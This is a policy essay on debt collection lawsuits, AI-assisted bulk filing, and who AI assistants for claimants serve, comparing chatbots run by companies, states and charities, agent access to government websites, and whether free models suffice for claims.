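Debt collection suits made up about a quarter of civil cases in state courts in 2013, according to *Is Now The Time To Reform How Courts Handle Debt Cases?* (Penton, 2020). In Oregon, the share was 52% in 2022, according to the Debt Collection Lab's *Oregon Findings Chartbook*. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2024) reported that there were at least 2 million of these suits nationwide in 2022 and perhaps 4.7 million, with the exact number uncertain because courts do not label all their cases.

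Most people sued over a debt never respond. The court then usually enters a default judgment, an automatic win for the company, which can let it take money from the person's wages or bank account. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022) reports that up to 82% of debt suits end this way. Nearly all the companies have lawyers, but often fewer than 4% of the people sued do. In Oregon, fewer than 4% of the people sued file an answer. Many who don't respond probably do owe the money, but without an answer, the court may never learn that the amount is wrong or that the company has sued the wrong person.

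The biggest companies that sue over debts are growing fast. *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026) reports that in four states with data, LVNV Funding filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019, and 23% of all debt suits in 2025. Such companies are what Galanter called repeat players, litigants who go to court often, and repeat players have rarely had such passive opponents.

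Cheaper technology helps to explain the growth. The law professor David Freeman Engstrom said in The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) that debt buyers can now profit from smaller balances because each extra suit costs less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company collects 21% of the money it sues for. If a suit costs $150, the company profits only on debts above about $714. If the cost falls to $100, that threshold falls to about $476.

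It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. The National Center for State Courts' *GenAI Revolutionizing Court Filings* cites a warning that generative AI lets debt collectors file small cases in large numbers. At least one company, Litmas, sells AI drafting software to debt collection law firms. But none of these sources counts the suits that firms have filed with AI. Debt suits also fell during the pandemic, so part of the increase since then is a return to earlier levels.

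AI could also help the people being sued, even if it were not very good. Bulk suing is profitable because almost nobody answers. Suppose each case that is answered costs the company an extra $500. If 4% of people answer, the average cost of a suit rises by $20, and if 40% answer, it rises by $200. The company would then have to drop many of its small cases. A free chatbot that got people to file a simple answer on time might therefore help defendants more than an excellent one that few people used. However, people who are afraid to open the letter will not ask a chatbot about it.

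Courts and legislatures can protect people who never respond. Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that require companies to attach documents such as a recent statement or the original contract. In Los Angeles, the court is working with Stanford researchers on AI that helps staff check the paperwork in debt claims. Early results suggest that staff using it make 53% fewer errors and take 33% less time, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. If the court checks every claim, people being sued benefit even without an agent.

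### Three assistants for Savita

Savita could take her objection to a general chatbot, an assistant run by the state, or one run by a charity or legal-aid body. They differ most in the information they can access and whose interests they serve.

| | General chatbot | State assistant | Charity or legal-aid assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | The user, within limits set by a company that wants to make money | The public, under an agency that may also decide the claim | The client, as far as the charity's budget allows |
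| What it can see | Public websites and whatever the user shares | Possibly the state's own records about the user | What the client shares, plus the charity's experience of similar cases |
| Who answers for mistakes | Mostly the user, who signs the form | The agency, if the law lets people rely on its advice | The charity, at least where its staff check the work |

A chatbot can act for someone only if the state lets it. In DemocracySpot's *Agents for the few, queues for the many*, Tiago Peixoto and Luke Jordan, who also worked on *RADAR*, point out that accountants already log in to tax portals with their clients' passwords because there is no formal way to delegate. They expect AI agents to do the same. Companies would then need high returns to justify the legal risk, so the best agents would go to people who could pay.

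A state assistant has the opposite advantage, because it could in principle look up the land record and the pending application. Some governments have started to build such systems. Ukraine's Diia.AI platform uses AI agents to deliver services. The country's digital minister wants people to be able to get what they need with a single request or voice message, Jordan and colleagues report. Estonia's Bürokratt connects AI assistants in more than 18 government organisations, so a citizen can describe a need and learn which steps and services apply, according to the Inter-American Development Bank.

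There is little evidence yet on how well such systems work for citizens. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 35 of the 36 countries it covered use AI in at least one area of government but have trouble measuring its effects and often do not get past pilots.

The bigger concern is loyalty. If Australia's welfare agency had run an assistant during Robodebt, it is hard to believe the assistant would have told Jane that a tribunal had already rejected income averaging. People might also worry that a question about cash earnings would trigger a review of their benefits, so it would help to let them ask general questions before they log in. Jordan and colleagues treat how much to offer before login as a design choice that governments must make, since outside agents can't help if an agency makes too little information available there.

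A charity has the clearest reason to be on Savita's side. It could also learn from thousands of cases, including unpublished tribunal decisions, which would give people who claim once some of the advantages of a repeat player. But it works on a far smaller scale than the commercial chatbots. Frank Bold, in the Czech Republic, has received only a few thousand questions.

Whoever runs the assistant also writes its instructions, and these can matter more than the model. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, among the factors the researchers varied, what they told the agents about the cost of delay explained 90% of the differences in how the two sides shared the gains. An agency that wanted to clear a backlog could tell its assistant to encourage quick settlements, and claimants would have no way of knowing. Instructions do not always have this effect. In Anthropic's market, people who asked their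 agents to bargain aggressively did no better than those who did not.

Peixoto and Jordan propose a digital power of attorney, which would let people authorise an agent from an approved list to sign for them in named services. The government would pay the companies a fixed fee for each successful application and offer its own agent from the start. The list would make it clear who the agent acts for, but approvals could become slow and outdated, as Peixoto and Jordan admit. That would send richer people back to unlisted agents. The fixed fee would also encourage companies to look for easy applicants, much as representatives in American disability hearings prefer strong cases. A higher fee for difficult cases would reduce that problem.

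Sharp and colleagues add that a government that guaranteed access through a single supplier could become locked in to it. Paying several companies and charities avoids this, but means there are more agents to check.

### Government sites that agents cannot use

Even a loyal agent has to be able to reach the service. Jordan and colleagues ranked 166 countries by a combined score for chatbots' explanations and agents' access. Estonia came first with 8.18 out of ten, followed by Norway with 8.03. Of the other countries discussed here, Britain came fifth, Brazil 11th, Kenya 42nd, India 43rd and Pakistan 129th. North Korea, Eritrea and Turkmenistan came last.

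Agents lagged behind chatbots everywhere, but most of all in Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

| | Chatbots' explanations | Agents' access |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 8.73 | 3.61 |
| South Africa | 8.44 | 3.33 |

The United Arab Emirates had a gap almost as wide. Côte d'Ivoire and Togo had the narrowest gaps, and Ghana did much better overall than its level of digital development would predict. Jordan and colleagues suspect that newer and more elaborate sites are harder for software to navigate, though they did not measure how the sites were built. A standard UN index of digital government explains 69% of the variation in the chatbots' scores but only about a quarter of the variation in the agents'. A government could therefore do well in the usual rankings without noticing that agents cannot use its site.

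The agents' scores are based only on birth certificates, and all the agents connected from one location in the United States. A site that blocks foreign traffic might work for an agent that a resident runs at home. Because some blocking is sensible, Jordan and colleagues recommend easier access to public information but not to logins, payments and identity checks.

Chatbots did nearly as well for low-income countries as for rich ones on specific detail and depth, but their average score for linking to a working official source was only 1.04 out of 3, compared with 2.04 for rich countries. Someone who follows a dead link may end up paying a broker to find the right office. In five countries, including Chad and Eritrea, there was no online birth certificate service for an agent to reach.

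Chatbots also do better for countries whose main administrative language is common on the web. A government that publishes in Hausa or Quechua gains nothing from this, though publishing the same pages in English or French would help. The study used only English questions, so it did not test how chatbots respond to questions in Quechua.

If a land office blocks agents, Savita cannot have hers check her father's record every morning, but a developer can still pay someone to do it by hand. Some governments are starting to open direct channels for AI systems, including the US Government Publishing Office for official documents and India for official statistics, but neither channel lets an agent apply for anything. Jordan and colleagues suggest registers of certified agents that residents can authorise, with subsidies to keep access equal. Without subsidies, certification could become another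 cost that large firms can afford and charities can't.

### Could a free model be good enough?

Optimists can accept all this and still argue that most people do not need the best agent. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, argues in the Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that poorer countries can benefit from small, cheap tools adapted to local conditions, without large models.

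In Liang and Xu's experiment, moving from the weakest models to the mid-range ones removed nearly all the loss-making deals, and moving up to the strongest removed only the last 0.6%. *PieArena* (2026), a test of how much value two negotiators can create together, found that some models did worse than people when used alone, but none did significantly worse with extra software to guide them. If claims work similarly, a free model with a well-designed tool around it could handle a routine pension application about as well as an expensive one.

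However, neither experiment involved a claim under rules, and both supplied all the facts for the task. A real claimant has to know which facts matter, so an agent that asks the right questions may be more useful than one that writes better. Cheap and expensive agents could also differ most in their ability to ask those questions.

Sharp and colleagues propose measuring the gap between free and premium agents on standard tasks. For public services, researchers could start with closed cases in which the correct decision is known, perhaps because an appeal settled it. They would give people with different levels of schooling the original documents and a randomly assigned free or paid agent. Officials who did not know which agent had prepared a claim would then decide it under the normal rules.

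The most useful result would be the share of entitled people whom officials wrongly refused, broken down by agent and level of schooling. If about 90% of decisions are right, detecting a gap of 2 percentage points would take about 3,600 people per group at each level of schooling, by a rule of thumb for sample size. If the gap was smaller than that even among people who had left school early, free agents would be good enough for those claims.

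The researchers should repeat the test with a payslip missing or a name misspelled, since free agents may do well on tidy files and badly on messy ones. For land, they would also need to have a free agent and a paid agent argue opposite sides of a settled dispute, then swap sides. If the paid agent won more often from both sides, that would show the free one was not good enough for Savita.
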